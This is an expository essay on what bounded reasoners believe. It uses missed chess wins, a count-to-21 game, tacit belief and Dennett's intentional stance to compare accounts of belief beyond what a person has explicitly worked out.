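# What bounded reasoners believe: information held in principle and information believed or usable

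## What is the puzzle about a player who misses a winning move?

A bounded reasoner has limited time, memory and computing power, as every human and every computer does. Philosophers disagree about what bounded reasoners believe, because anyone's beliefs have consequences that the person has never worked out, and it is unclear which of these, if any, the person already believes. Mark Jago (2006) raises the problem in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* with the example of a chess player who knows the rules, sees where every piece stands and wants to win. A certain series of moves would win him the game, but he has little time and can think only a few moves ahead, so he plays something else and loses. If someone showed him the winning moves afterwards, he might well reply that he could have found them himself with more time or if he had been able to think further ahead.

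Jago holds that the player's experience made information about the winning strategy available to him. He adds in a note that one might be tempted to deny even this, since the player could not get at the information in a useful form. Either way, the position on the board meant that the player could win, and he did not act on this.

### Why the rules and the position settle whether a win exists

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and the board allows only finitely many positions. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a position could be defined mathematically, without relying on a "perfect player" or any other psychological notion. According to *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017), the result now named after him is that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can guarantee at least a draw. A player can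 force a win if they have a way to win whatever the opponent does.

One can see why this holds by marking positions, starting from the end of the game. Mark every checkmate as a win for the side that gave it, and leave stalemates and other drawn endings unmarked. Then go through the remaining positions again and again, following two rules:

- If the player to move can reach a position marked as a win for that player, give the present position the same mark.
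- If every legal move leads to a position marked as a win for the opponent, mark the present position as a win for the opponent.

Since the number of positions is finite, a full pass eventually adds no new marks. In any unmarked position from which play can continue, the player to move has no move to a won position and at least one move that avoids a lost position, since otherwise the position would be marked. That move leads to another unmarked position. Each side can therefore avoid defeat for as long as the game lasts, so the position is a draw.

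Schwalbe and Walker (1997) point out in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that Zermelo himself argued differently. He considered all the ways a game can continue from a position and asked whether some subset of them lets White win whatever Black does. He cared more about how long a forced win can take, and he answered that it never takes more moves than there are positions. His proof of this had a gap, which the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár closed in the late 1920s.

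The missed win in Jago's case is a fact about the position even if nobody ever finds it. Zermelo recognized that such facts can be hard to find. In Schwalbe and Walker's translation, he writes that the number of possible continuations is a "practically insurmountable obstacle" to exact analysis, and he calls the value of the starting position "still open".

It is still open today. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) distinguishes three ways to solve a game. An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position, a weak solution gives a strategy that secures this value from the start, and a strong solution gives best play from every legal position. Nobody has yet solved chess in any of these senses. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* noted that most games between chess programs end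 in draws, as do most correspondence games in which the players may use computers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that perfect play leads to a draw.

Computers have run the marking procedure on positions with few pieces, producing what are called tablebases. Lichess, a free chess site, announced in *Op1* (February 2026) that tables exist for seven pieces, kings included, and that there is now a partial table for eight. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These include about 5.0 × 10^14 legal positions, or 1.3% of all legal positions with eight pieces. Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables soon, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. Some of the wins in the new table are far beyond any human player. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) links to one that takes 584 moves, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty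 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Top players also miss wins, as Jago's player does. In 1976 Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, two of the strongest players of their time, drew a game that had reached a position the tables now show to be won for White. Lichess describes the win as tricky to find even with a chess program's help.

### A game small enough to solve on paper

Chess is too large for anyone to lay out what the player missed, but a much smaller game has the same structure. A total starts at 0, and two players take turns adding 1 or 2. Whoever reaches 21 wins.

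Working backwards from 21 shows which moves win. A player who faces 19 or 20 can go straight to 21. A player who faces 18 must leave 19 or 20, and so loses to a competent opponent. A player who leaves 18 can therefore force a win. A player who faces 15 must leave 16 or 17, and the opponent can then leave 18. So a player who leaves 15 can also force a win, and the same reasoning applies to 12, 9, 6 and 3.

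A player can win by leaving a multiple of 3. If the opponent then adds 1, the player adds 2, and if the opponent adds 2, the player adds 1. Each pair of moves adds 3, so the player can keep leaving multiples of 3 until reaching 21. The opponent can never leave one, because adding 1 or 2 to a multiple of 3 does not give another. The second player can always leave 3 on their first turn, so the first player loses against correct play.

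Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, describe the family of such games. If each player may add any number from 1 to k, the totals worth leaving the opponent are k + 1 apart, counting back from the end. They note that people new to the game usually start with forward analysis, where they think through their own possible moves, then the replies, then their answers to those replies. This becomes unmanageable when the end is many moves away.

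The table shows how fast it does so. At each total listed, the winning move is to add 2. The third column gives the number of plies a player must look ahead to see the game won, where a ply is one move by one player.

| Total facing the player | Total to leave | Plies needed to see the win | Ways the rest of the game could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 | 15 | 5 | 34 |
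| 10 | 12 | 7 | 144 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 10,946 |

At 16, for instance, someone who can look only three plies ahead will find the win, because they can see themselves moving to 18, the opponent moving to 19 or 20, and themselves moving to 21. At 13 the same person will not find the win, because three plies reach 19 at most, so they see no line of play that ends the game. Someone who knows the rule about multiples of 3 doesn't need to look ahead at all. The game is easy once explained, but most people miss the solution at first, as Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler report in *Epiphany in the Game of 21* (2010).

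### Belief as truth in every open possibility

Suppose a player faces a total of 10, knows the rules, and can look three plies ahead. Whether she believes that adding 2 wins depends on what belief is, and one widely used model of belief implies an answer that almost nobody would accept.

To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief shows in what a person says and does, and it persists when they aren't thinking about it. For example, a sleeping chess player still believes that bishops move diagonally. A statement is a logical consequence of others if it cannot be false while all of them are true. A set of statements is deductively closed if it contains all the logical consequences of its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* observes that the set of all truths is closed, because truths entail only other truths. A person's beliefs may or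 may not be closed. A person is logically omniscient if their beliefs are closed and include every logical truth.

The possible-worlds model makes everyone logically omniscient. A possible world is a complete way things might be, or in Wolfgang Schwarz's words, "a maximally specific possibility" (*Logic 2*). Information rules out worlds. A detective who learns that the gardener was out of town can discard all the worlds in which the gardener did it. On the model, a person believes whatever is true in every world their beliefs leave open.

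Let B be the set of worlds left open, and let [p] be the set of worlds in which p is true. The person believes p exactly when B ⊆ [p], that is, when p is true in every world in B. Now suppose that the person believes p₁, …, pₙ, and that q follows from them. Then p₁, …, pₙ are all true in every world in B. Since q follows from them, q is also true in every world in B. Hence B ⊆ [q], and the person believes q. Logical truths are true in all worlds, including those in B, so the person believes them too.

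The beliefs of the player who faces 10 leave open only worlds where the total is 10 and the rules are as she takes them to be. Arithmetic is the same in all possible worlds, so adding 2 gives her a forced win in each of these worlds. According to the model, she therefore believes that it does. The same reasoning applies to Jago's chess player, with a longer chain of moves.

Choosing a different B does not help. For the player not to believe that adding 2 wins, B would have to include a world in which it does not win. In any such world, either the rules are different or the total is not 10, so if B included one, she would no longer believe the rules or would no longer believe the total. This model therefore cannot represent someone who believes the rules and the total but does not believe that adding 2 wins.

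In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Kurt Konolige imagines two computer programs about to play chess. One establishes that the other knows the rules, and infers that it must therefore know whether White has a forced win from the start. The other agrees on reflection, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. They wrongly assume that whoever believes something believes all its consequences. No computer Konolige could foresee would be able to search the whole game to find out whether White has a forced win.

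Still, the model is partly right. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes making a chess move that lets his opponent mate him in two. A friend could have explained the danger one step at a time (the bishop can go there, then you have only these two replies), and he would already have known each step. In one sense he had known about the danger all along, but not in the sense that would have stopped him from making the move.

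### Two errors, and what depends on them

Someone describing what such a player believes can make two opposite errors. One is to assume that he believes every consequence of his beliefs. Jago calls these consequences commitments. A player who accepts the rules and the position is committed to there being a winning move, and if he denied it, one could use what he already accepts to show him that he was wrong. But a person can be committed to something without believing it. Otherwise, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe all its theorems.

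The other error is to say that the player believes only what he has consciously thought. In one of Jago's examples, a person about to sit down believes that the chair will stay where it is and bear his weight, though he has probably not thought about it. In another, a chess player believes that his opponent's rook will not turn into a bishop overnight. If belief required conscious thought, people would have very few beliefs, and most of what they do would have no explanation.

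The difference between the two errors shows up first in prediction. When the player who looks three plies ahead is at 13, someone who credits her with believing all the consequences of the rules will predict that she adds 2. But she can see no difference between her two moves, and if she picks one at random, the prediction fails half the time. At 19, she will add 2 and win, as anyone would predict. But someone who credits her only with conscious thoughts has no grounds for that prediction until she has had the thought.

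Jago argues against the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method, which starts by ascribing to people the beliefs that a rational agent ought to have. Jago objects that this method predicts that the chess player will find the win every time. It also makes the loss hard to explain. If the player wanted to win and believed that a certain move would do it, playing another move looks perverse. The natural explanation is that he ran out of time, but we can give that explanation only if we grant that he did not believe the move was winning.

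The difference matters most to the players themselves when they are blamed for a move. Jago compares two people who make bad moves. One thinks that the opponent's queen can move only one square at a time. The other is a novice who misses a win that an advanced chess computer would take several hours to find. Jago says that we can blame the first player, but that nobody would blame the novice for missing the win. An attributer who credits people with believing every consequence of their beliefs can't explain this contrast, since the novice then seems to have thrown away a win that she believed she had. An attributer who credits people only with what has crossed their minds excuses too much. A player who loses the game by adding 1 at 19 could plead that it had not crossed his mind that 19 and 2 make 21, and the attributer would have to agree that he did not believe it.

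Jago concludes that a person believes at least everything they have actually judged to be so, and at most everything those judgements commit them to. In chess the gap between these bounds is enormous, and even in the game of 21 they leave easy cases undecided. A player who faces 16 and has not yet begun to think would need a few seconds to see that adding 2 wins. She may already believe it or only be about to, and Jago's bounds allow either answer.

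## What do people already believe without having thought of it?

Someone reading in a library believes that no elephants are dancing in the room, though she has probably never considered the matter. If asked, she would say so at once, and she would be astonished to find she was wrong. Philosophers call a belief explicit if the person's mind contains a representation of it, such as a sentence in memory. If the reader has a belief about the elephants, it is tacit, meaning that she already holds it although she has never considered it or stored it separately.

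If all beliefs were explicit, people would believe far less than they seem to. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on for every larger number. She would agree with each of these claims if asked, would be surprised to learn that it was false, and relies on it when she acts. She would have many beliefs about the beer even without the large numbers, because she could describe it by its place, price, brand, container and other features. Nine such features with ten possible values each give a billion closely related beliefs. If she had stored even 1% of them separately, her memory would hold ten million sentences about the beer in her fridge.

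### Beliefs as stored sentences

Most philosophers of mind accept representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays a certain role in thought and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) gives the example of a robot whose memory contains a sentence, in machine language, meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When asked what water is made of, the robot finds the sentence and uses it to answer. Jerry Fodor thought that people work in much the same way, with sentences in an inner "language of thought". Philosophers sometimes say that a believed sentence is in the person's "belief box". *Belief* explains that the box is only a metaphor for the difference between believing something and, for example, merely imagining it.

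The view that beliefs are like sentences stored in memory explains well why a sleeping chess player still believes that bishops move diagonally. The sentence stays in his memory, and when he plays, he retrieves it and it helps cause his move. The view also explains why anyone who can think that the rook attacks the queen can think that the queen attacks the rook. On this view, the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

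On its own, though, this picture leaves out beliefs that people hold without having thought of them, such as those about elephants. Several of its defenders, including Hartry Field, William Lycan and Mark Crimmins, noticed this between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The usual solution is that people tacitly believe whatever they can quickly infer from what they have stored. Suppose Cynthia has stored the sentence that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She can quickly infer that there are fewer than five bottles of it there and, since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer, that there is beer in the fridge. A few stored sentences could then account for all her beliefs about the beer.

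Gilbert Harman (1984) gives a reason for not storing the rest. Anyone who believes p could infer "p or q" for any q. Storing all these conclusions would fill the mind with trivialities, and Harman holds that people should avoid such clutter. Tacit beliefs do not add to it, however many there are. Harman also denies that the laws of logic are rules for reasoning. Logically, q follows from p and "if p then q", but someone who believes both premises need not add q to their beliefs. They may not care whether q is true, or q may be so implausible that they should give up one of the premises instead.

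The policy of avoiding clutter concerns what to store, and doesn't settle which unstored conclusions a person believes. In *Change in view* (2008), an extract from his 1986 book, Harman treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing, since a representation is either in memory or not. He treats implicit belief as a matter of degree, which depends on how easily and automatically the person can infer something from their explicit beliefs. Other writers use "implicit" differently. In the computer scientist Hector Levesque's logic of belief, for instance, a person implicitly believes everything that follows from their explicit beliefs, however hard it is to infer.

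Some representationalists think that beliefs are stored in something more like a map than a list of sentences. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows, without any inference, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this view credits people with too many beliefs. If Jago's chess player believed everything that follows from the rules and his mental picture of the board, he would believe that he had the win he missed.

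### When an easy inference is not yet a belief

The theory that people believe whatever they can quickly infer also counts too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But Schwitzgebel argues that, unless she spends a lot of time thinking about divisibility, she does not believe this until she has done the sum. Until then, she is only disposed to believe it.

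Schwitzgebel cites Robert Audi, who in 1994 distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds while not thinking of it, like the sleeping player's belief about bishops. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person does not yet hold. They are easy to confuse because each can lie dormant until something triggers it. Audi characterizes dispositions by what triggers them and what happens then, which helps to tell the two apart. Suppose someone asks two people whether 112 is divisible by 3. One of them worked it out last week and remembers the answer, so her "no" expresses a belief she already had. The other adds up the digits and forms the belief on the spot.

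The distinction weakens the most natural argument for tacit belief, which is that the person would agree at once if asked. They might already have believed it, or they might have formed the belief on hearing the question. Mandelbaum and Ballarini discuss the claim that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. They say their readers presumably did not believe this beforehand, but that one may want to say the readers tacitly believed it, because they would have agreed.

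If prompt agreement doesn't separate Cynthia's beliefs about her beer from the case of 112, the difference may be that she relies on those beliefs, as Schwitzgebel remarks. Suppose she invites 200 guests and goes out to buy more beer. She may never have thought that she has fewer than 200 bottles, but her plans already depend on it. Suppose instead that someone who knows the rule about digits has to seat 112 guests at three tables of equal size. They may start setting the tables and discover only at the end that one guest is left over. Until they do the sum, nothing in their plans or expectations reflects that 112 is not divisible by 3.

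This test is not conclusive by itself. A person who walks into a room without watching out for elephants may only lack the belief that there are any. A baby lacks that belief too, but nobody would say that the baby therefore believes there are none. The adult can also say that there are none and draw conclusions from it, so the case for tacit belief has to rest on behavior, statements and inferences together. The test also doesn't draw a sharp line between belief and a disposition to believe. Schwitzgebel grants that this border is fuzzy, but there can still be clear cases on both sides.

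A defender of the quick-inference theory could appeal to Harman's word "automatically". Cynthia does not have to try to infer that she has fewer than 101 beers, whereas people usually have to decide to add up the digits of 112. The same reply helps with Schwitzgebel's objection about people with conflicting beliefs. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, and the proof is short. Someone who has stored both p and not-p can prove any q by assuming that q is false, noting that p and not-p contradict each other, and rejecting the assumption. If quick inference were enough for tacit belief, anyone with a contradiction in memory would tacitly believe everything. But hardly anybody makes inferences like this automatically.

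The theory also has to specify where the inference starts. In the game of 21, each step of reasoning backwards from the end is easy. If people believed whatever they could easily infer from their beliefs, tacit ones included, a player who knew the rules would believe the solution to the whole game before anyone had moved. To avoid this, the theory has to count the difficulty of the whole chain of inferences, starting from what she has stored. Tacit belief then depends on skill as well as memory. A strong chess player may see a win immediately in a position where a beginner who has stored the same rules would need an hour.

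### A remembered rule, an obvious consequence and a missed win

The player who can look three plies ahead in the game of 21 has read and remembers that whoever reaches 21 wins. She believes this even when she is not thinking about it, and she does not have to infer it from anything.

Now the total reaches 19, which she has never faced before. She has never thought about whether adding 2 wins from here, but to work it out she only has to combine the rule with a sum she has known since childhood. Even if she had to move instantly, she would add 2 and expect to win. Her case is close to Cynthia's, and it is natural to say that she believes adding 2 will win as soon as she sees the total. Someone who applies Audi's distinction strictly could still say that she forms the belief at that moment, but an attributer should expect the same behavior from her either way.

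When the total is 16, a player with a few seconds to think will try out her moves and the replies and find that adding 2 wins. If she has to move before she can work this out, she may just as easily add 1. Her choice does not yet reflect the fact that adding 2 wins, so it is better to say that she is disposed to believe it than that she already believes it.

At 10 she misses the win, and she may not even be disposed to believe that adding 2 wins. If someone asks her whether it does, she will look three plies ahead, see no end to the game, and say that she doesn't know. With a pencil and half an hour she might work it out. So whether she is disposed to believe it depends on how much time and help she is given. Jago's chess player, who said afterwards that he could have found the win with more time, was describing such a disposition.

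### Belief as a matter of degree

All of these verdicts assume that a person either has a belief or lacks it. Schwitzgebel (2002) rejects this assumption in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* and compares having a belief to having a personality trait. People associate being hot-tempered with a cluster of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight. He calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype, and to be hot-tempered is just to match it well enough.

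On Schwitzgebel's account, beliefs have stereotypes too. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge covers behaviour, experience and thought. It includes being disposed to say that there is beer there, to go to the fridge when one wants a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person believes something if they match its stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, and whoever attributes the belief judges what is appropriate in the context. Someone who says that a player knows the rules of the game of 21 will expect her to win from 19 but not from 10, so she can lose from 10 and still match the stereotype for believing the rules.

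People can also have an excuse for failing to show a disposition. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel doesn't count this as evidence against the belief, since in other circumstances Joe would act like anyone else who has it. Schwitzgebel thinks distraction and apparent failures of reasoning are weaker excuses, and can leave it vague what the person believes. One such case is a strong player who misses a win only because a phone rings. The player who looks three plies ahead from 10 is different, because she lacks nearly all the relevant dispositions even when nothing disturbs her. She doesn't expect to win by adding 2, wouldn't say that it wins, and wouldn't be surprised to lose.

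Schwitzgebel recognizes cases in which it is not quite right to say either that someone believes something or that they don't. The player at 16 might be one, since she will soon say that adding 2 wins but hesitates for the moment. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom believing that ice is dangerously thin includes being "unhesitant" in telling oneself and others so.

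Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, discuss four of Schwitzgebel's own examples:

- Someone once knew without thinking that an old friend was called Konstantin. Twenty years later they can recall the name only with effort, and twenty years after that only with a helpful prompt.
- Juliet, a professor, declares that all races are equally beautiful, but in trials she responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty.
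- Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but at other times he treats religion as metaphor and does not defend it in debates.
- Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. The next morning he takes his usual route anyway.

It seems wrong to insist that each of them either believes the claim or doesn't. On Schwitzgebel's account, once someone has described how Ben is disposed to act, feel and think, there is nothing more to find out about what he believes.

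### The representationalist reply

Representationalists answer that we still need to find out what is in memory and what can access it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. A person may have a sentence in memory but be unable to retrieve it, or may need the right prompt to do so. Moore and Botterill explain the case of Konstantin this way, since the person could not recognize the name if it had left their memory. They hold that Antonio has two conflicting beliefs and that the setting determines which one he acts on. They suggest that in the cases of Ben and Juliet, unconscious processes work against a conscious belief. They compare these cases to blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex say they cannot see objects in part of their visual field, yet can steer around them.

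In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel replies that to make sense of the claim that someone has two contradictory beliefs, one has to explain when they act on each, and that this explanation already describes their dispositions. He allows that there might be a stored representation whenever someone believes something, but he does not define belief by it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this leaves too much unexplained. They cite a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form in which people represented the task, because someone looking for "non-diamonds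 and non-hearts" has to convert each spade into those terms. This is good evidence that the form of a representation affects what people can do with it. It is weaker evidence that every belief is a stored sentence, since a dispositionalist can accept that representations help explain why people have the dispositions they do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that which beliefs people have stored is an empirical question. If someone has stored the sentence that there are eight planets but not that there are fewer than 127, she should take longer to judge the latter, because she has to infer it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could carry out such a test. Response times also depend on other things, such as how long it takes to understand the words, and he knows of no evidence from cognitive science for a sharp division between stored and tacit beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves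 say that response times alone are not enough to determine what a person has stored.

They say that people literally believe what they have stored, and accept that a scientific theory of belief will often conflict with everyday descriptions of what people believe. Taken strictly, this means that the reader in the library has no belief about elephants until someone raises the subject. An attributer could accept that and still predict what she will say, but only by knowing which inferences she makes immediately. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, takes a position between the two views. He rejects the view that to believe something is to store it explicitly, and identifies belief with being disposed to use an appropriate representation.

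A failure of access can explain why someone can't recall a name, but the player who misses the win never stored the conclusion that adding 2 wins from 10, so she has no such sentence in memory to retrieve. Schwarz describes people in her position as having all the information they need without having "put it together" in a form they can act on.

### Stored sentences that are out of reach

In 1991 Robert Stalnaker, who defends the possible-worlds model of belief, objected that the stored-sentence picture wrongly suggests that stored beliefs are ready for use and that everything else takes work. Finding a sentence in a large memory can take work too, and someone may search for a long time or fail. A person may also immediately produce an answer they have never stored. Stalnaker thinks that explaining what people do depends on which information they can access, whether or not they have stored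 it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede in a note that stored beliefs are not always quicker to use. Retrieving the password for a website one hasn't visited in a while may take longer than judging whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, a question most people have never considered. They reply that stored beliefs are quicker when other things are equal. That may be true, but other things are often not equal, and anyone predicting what a person will do needs to know what that person can recall or work out in time.

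The game of 21 allows the same comparison. Suppose one player read years ago that you win by leaving the total at a multiple of 3. The rule is still in his memory, and he would recognize it if he saw it. But it doesn't come to mind during the game, and at 16 he adds 1. His friend has never heard of the rule, but at 16 she tries out the possible moves, sees in a few seconds that she should leave 18, and adds 2.

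## How rational must we assume someone is in order to say what they believe?

People can't look into each other's memories, but they often attribute beliefs to each other and are usually right. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing risks her life on the assumption that the approaching driver has seen her and does not want to hit her. Philosophers called interpretivists think this practice shows what belief is. On their view, a person has whatever beliefs figure in the best interpretation of their behavior, whether or not their memory contains a matching sentence. But beliefs and desires explain behavior only if the person acts on them more or less sensibly, so an interpreter has to assume some degree of rationality. The player who misses a win is a hard case for interpreters who assume a high degree of rationality.

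### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works it out from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, which Dennett had developed in *Intentional Systems* (1971), one predicts behavior from beliefs and desires, as follows:

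1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute to the agent belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but few people care about this, so the rule does not usually attribute a belief about it. Dennett admits that the rule attributes somewhat too much, because people forget things, and that it leaves out false beliefs. He thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who believes a false story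 may be right that Jones told it to him, that Jones is clever, and that Jones did not mean to deceive him.

Dennett holds that a system believes something if and only if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. How well an interpretation predicts is an objective fact, so he does not think belief is a matter of taste. We could interpret a lectern as wanting to stay at the center of the civilized world and believing that it is already there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we knew that already, so the interpretation adds no predictive power. With people, treating them as having beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

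Donald Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about an interpreter who does not yet know a speaker's language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what she means, and vice versa. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter starts by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and that they fit together. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, quotes Davidson as requiring "a large degree of rationality and consistency", but argues that in practice Davidson requires perfect consistency. Davidson doubts, for instance, that anything could convince us that a man prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by such inconsistent preferences.

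In 1982, the computer scientist Allen Newell made the related proposal that we can describe a person or a computer at the "knowledge level", mentioning only goals and knowledge and not how the agent stores or processes anything. Behavior at this level follows one principle: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell regarded the resulting predictions as approximations, because real agents have a limited ability to process what they know.

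### Why the method predicts that the player finds the win

The player in the game of 21 who can look three plies ahead now faces a total of 10. She wants to win, and she has learned the rules and seen the total. Dennett starts by assuming that people believe all the implications of their beliefs. The rules and the total imply that adding 2 wins, so on this assumption she believes it, and by the fourth step we predict that she will add 2. In fact, she sees no difference between her moves and is just as likely to add 1.

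Jago points out that the method makes equally bad predictions about students. A student taking a first logic exam believes that she should answer the questions and give the answers she believes are true. If she also believed everything that followed from what she had learned, she would do very well, yet few students get full marks.

Dennett thinks that chess shows the strength of the intentional stance. A player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are plausible, and someone who takes the intentional stance can expect one of those. This fairly describes how people predict chess moves, but it does not follow from the assumption of perfect rationality. A perfect reasoner would know whether each move wins, draws or loses. If exactly one move wins, a perfect reasoner who wants to win has no reason to play any other. The half-dozen plausible moves are the ones that look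 good to someone who cannot calculate to the end of the game.

Cherniak has a general explanation for why this is easy to overlook. Theorists who assume ideal rationality often cannot work out the ideal action themselves, so they do not notice when people fail to choose it. In effect, they predict behavior from the inferences people can feasibly make, even if they think they are using the ideal.

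### The vendor who gave the wrong change

According to Dennett, when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different goals, and only then question whether they are rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich replies with the example of a neighborhood boy who sells him lemonade and gives him the wrong change. Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich of two cents. He would explain a wrong answer in a psychologist's reasoning test the same way, and he sees nothing incoherent in such explanations.

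Jago reports that Dennett replied by asking what there is to explain. If the vendor miscalculated, or his brain briefly malfunctioned, he had no reason for giving the wrong change, and we should not look for beliefs and desires that would make sense of it. Elsewhere Dennett says that predicting lapses is outside the scope of intentional explanation. Predicting them rigorously would require the design stance or the physical stance, as with a faulty clock.

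Jago accepts this reply for the vendor, who probably could not say why he made the mistake. He argues that it fails for the chess player, who can explain his mistake by his limited resources. The player wanted to win and chose his move based on what he had time to see. This explanation appeals only to his beliefs and desires, and nothing in him malfunctioned. An intentional stance that could not explain such moves would explain very little of how people play chess.

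Cases like the player at 10 need one qualification. If she adds 1 because she sees no difference between her moves, she has no reason for adding 1 rather than 2, and her beliefs explain only why she was indifferent. That is still more than anyone can explain about the vendor on Dennett's view, and an attributer can use it to predict that she will be indifferent again at 13.

Stich's closest parallel to the missed win concerns Oscar, a safety engineer whose job is to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies that Oscar's data logically entailed an equation that every competent safety engineer recognizes as a sign of danger. But deriving the equation requires a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. Oscar has an excellent defense, because no one could have been expected to believe that the data entailed the equation. Anyone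 who assumed that Oscar believed every consequence of his data would have to reject this defense.

### Starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards

Dennett knows that nobody is perfectly rational. In *True Believers*, he proposes that the attributer start with the ideal and revise it "downward as circumstances dictate". The attributer need only assume that a person is rational enough to draw the implications that bear on their present situation. This avoids crediting people with every useless consequence of their beliefs. It does not settle what to say about a player who misses a win, because which move wins is directly relevant to the player's situation. Dennett says that limited powers of inference raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation", and he sets them aside.

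Jago objects that Dennett does not say what to measure or how far to revise it. Without a measure, someone attributing beliefs can only remove whichever ones the person turns out not to have acted on. This method could be made to fit any behavior after the fact, so it would not predict any.

Jago considers a measure from the logician Jaakko Hintikka that counts how deeply a statement nests phrases such as "there is" and "for every". The statement "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is an answer that wins" nests three of them, and a player must look three plies ahead to see that it is true, so the measure seems well suited to games. But Jago objects that it limits only what people can infer from statements containing such phrases. It still assumes that everyone reasons perfectly about statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. In the game of 21, one can replace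 "there is a move" with "either adding 1 or adding 2", and write out the rest of the game the same way, with no nesting. On Hintikka's measure, the player who looks three plies ahead would then count as seeing the win from 10 after all.

Another approach is to rank beliefs by the length of their justification. Some beliefs come straight from experience and need no support from other beliefs. For any other belief, the length is the number of steps on the shortest path back to a set of beliefs that supports it. We could then start with everything a perfect reasoner would believe, discard the beliefs with the longest justifications first, and stop at a length the person can manage.

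Jago replies that no single cut-off on the length of justifications fits all of a person's beliefs. A mathematician who has worked on a theorem for months may have beliefs about it that rest on very long justifications, yet fail to believe things in another field that she could have justified in a few steps. A cut-off high enough to include her beliefs about the theorem also includes those other conclusions, most of which she has never considered, while one low enough to exclude them also excludes her beliefs about the theorem.

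He also argues that an attributer who starts at the top cannot always tell which justification a belief has. Suppose that to explain a player's moves we must credit her with three beliefs: that leaving 18 wins, that leaving 15 wins, and that if leaving 18 wins, so does leaving 15. She may have worked out the third and used it to get from the first to the second. Or she may have read in a book that both totals win and inferred the third trivially, since in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its second part is. Either line of reasoning would give her the same three beliefs, so we cannot tell from them how rational she is or how far to revise.

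Jago therefore builds up instead, starting with what the person has observed and asserted and adding only what they could infer from this in a limited number of steps. He develops this idea into a formal model of step-by-step reasoning. He admits that his first objection applies here too, because people do not reason equally far on every subject. He responds by leaving out inferences that are irrelevant to the behavior he wants to explain. But someone who revises downwards could also leave them out, so the main advantage of building up is knowing where each belief came from.

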